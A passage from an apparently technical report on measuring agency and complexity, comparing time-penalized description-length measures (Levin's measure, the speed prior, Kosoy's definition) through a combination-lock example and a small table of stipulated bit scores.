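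These scores depend on there being no shortcut, and Sunehag gives an example where there is one. In a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1, every cell repeatedly adds the value of its right-hand neighbour to its own, ignoring carries. A program that simulates each round needs 524,800 updates to calculate one cell after 1,024 rounds, which counts as 19 bits of time. But by then most of the terms cancel, and the answer is the sum of two of the original values. A program that uses this fact only has to scan about 1,024 cells, which counts as 10 bits.

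If someone found a quick way to unscramble the lock's display, the limit for 100 different locks would fall from 35 bits towards the length of the program for the shortcut. This would happen even for a machine that still tried every setting, because the score depends on the smallest combination of program length and running time that does as well, not on how the observed system works. A known program therefore gives only an upper limit. To show that a score that counts running time is high, one has to prove or assume that no short program is much faster. Cryptographers make such an assumption about one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Researchers have connected the existence of these functions to the difficulty of calculating time-bounded description lengths.

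### Deadlines and repeated trials

A simpler fix would be to set a deadline. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) distinguishes Levin's measure, which combines length and time, from time-bounded description length, which counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps. A deadline would work badly for the lock. If it allowed a million and a half tests, the exhaustive search's running time would add nothing to the score, which would be at most 15 bits. If it allowed only half a million, the search might not finish. Including two switch positions as a hint would shorten the search enough, but it would raise the limit on the score to 17 bits, plus the bits needed to say how to use the hint.

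*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that adding a deadline in the obvious way breaks a related measure called sophistication. Sophistication divides the description of a string into a model of its regularities and the remaining random detail. With a deadline, the model can always be a general-purpose interpreter that stops when time runs out. This interpreter is short, so every string has about the same sophistication. The short planner causes a similar problem for goals, since one general program can replace all the specific ones.

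Penalizing programs for the time they use can also fail if a system gets unlimited practice. Hernández-Orallo measures the difficulty of a task by the shortest policy that does acceptably well. If a policy may use any number of trials, it can try every program on the task and keep using the best. This policy doesn't need a description of the goal, because it can learn from its results. The difficulty of every solvable task is therefore at most a constant.

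Adding the logarithm of the running time solves this for a single trial. On sudoku puzzles, for example, the preferred policy changes from an exhaustive search to an efficient solver. But if we average the running time over endless trials, the time spent on the initial search vanishes from the average, and trying every program again carries little penalty. Hernández-Orallo suggests using a finite number of trials, but the measured difficulty then depends on that number.

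Kosoy's penalty for memory may prevent this, according to this report's own calculation. A policy could keep its circuit small by doing a small part of the search at each step, but it would have to remember which of the 2^n candidates it had reached, which takes about n bits of memory. Kosoy doesn't take the logarithm of memory, so with a weight of 1 per bit, the search still adds about n bits to the penalty.

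### Free planning on one side

If the class of devices includes every program, the length of an interpreter limits how much better an agent explanation can score than a device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this limit with the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output.

The speed prior creates the opposite problem. It penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning, because the method calculates the best actions for a goal without counting the time this takes. If every device can also be described as an agent with a tailor-made goal, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the goal's length twice, for example by changing its prior weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits.

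Suppose a 12-bit program spends 2^30 steps on a calculation that serves no purpose and then outputs the result. The tailor-made goal takes 16 bits. (These figures are stipulated for illustration.)

| Charge | Device | Agent with the tailor-made goal |
|---|---|---|
| Time charged to the device only | 42 | 16 |
| The same, with the goal counted twice | 42 | 32 |
| Time charged to the device and the goal | 42 | 46 |

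Doubling the penalty for the goal's length reduces the agent's lead from 26 bits to 10, but the program still looks like an agent. With 4 bits of overhead for the goal, doubling works only if the logarithm of the running time is less than the length of the program plus 8 bits. Doubling also lowers the score of an agent that really has a complicated goal. If the goal takes 200 bits to describe, the agent scores 200 bits lower, even if the goal is easy to evaluate.

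Penalizing the goal's running time works better. Checking whether the slow program satisfied the tailor-made goal requires running that program again, so evaluating the goal takes as much computation as producing the behaviour. Kosoy's definition applies this penalty by subtracting C(U) instead of K(U).

It would also be a mistake to penalize the agent for the computation it uses to plan. A device could then imitate any agent with the same penalty, apart from the addition for an interpreter, and nothing would look much like an agent. Kosoy's definition penalizes the comparison policies for the computation needed to find good actions, but penalizes the goal only for the computation needed to check them. The difference can be large for the locks, where good actions are quick to check but slow to find.

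This also means that a crude machine can get credit by trying every setting. Sunehag distinguishes grasp, how well a system can do with a given amount of work, from grind, reaching the same result by doing a lot of work. A score that accounts for computing time measures how hard a result is to achieve, so a machine that tries every setting gets as much credit as one with a better method.

### How much a logarithm can add

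Penalizing running time should help with evolved animals too. The earlier argument about a short program that simulates evolution still works when the baseline penalizes running time, but the limit on the creatures' average net score rises by the logarithm of the simulation's running time. If, for illustration, the simulation takes 10^50 steps, the limit rises by 166 bits.

That would be enough to separate animals from thermostats, but it is tiny compared with the 30,000 bits that a small chess engine might have if no shorter program played as well. A larger penalty for running time would raise the limit. At 10 bits per doubling, the same simulation would add 1,660 bits. But searching for the 20 switch positions would then add 200 bits, while writing them down would still take only 20, so Kosoy's reason for using the logarithm would no longer apply.

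The baseline that penalizes running time also needs new theorems, because the coding theorem, which links description length to probability, doesn't automatically hold when running time is limited. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* mentions a variant of time-bounded description length that has been especially useful because of its coding properties. Those properties make it a natural candidate for a time-bounded version of the score.

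Kosoy would ultimately prefer to base the agency measure on a "frugal universal prior", which would cover a wide range of environments and still allow efficient computation. Finding a suitable language for describing such environments remains an open problem. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) develops one approach. Existing algorithms that learn environments as automata slow down as the number of states grows, even if the automaton has a short description. For example, if someone sets the lock's 20 switches in a fixed order, an automaton that remembers every position chosen so far needs about two million states, although a few words describe it. Cataltepe and Kosoy instead build automata from smaller parts, in a language that better reflects the automata's description length, and define limits on complexity within that language.
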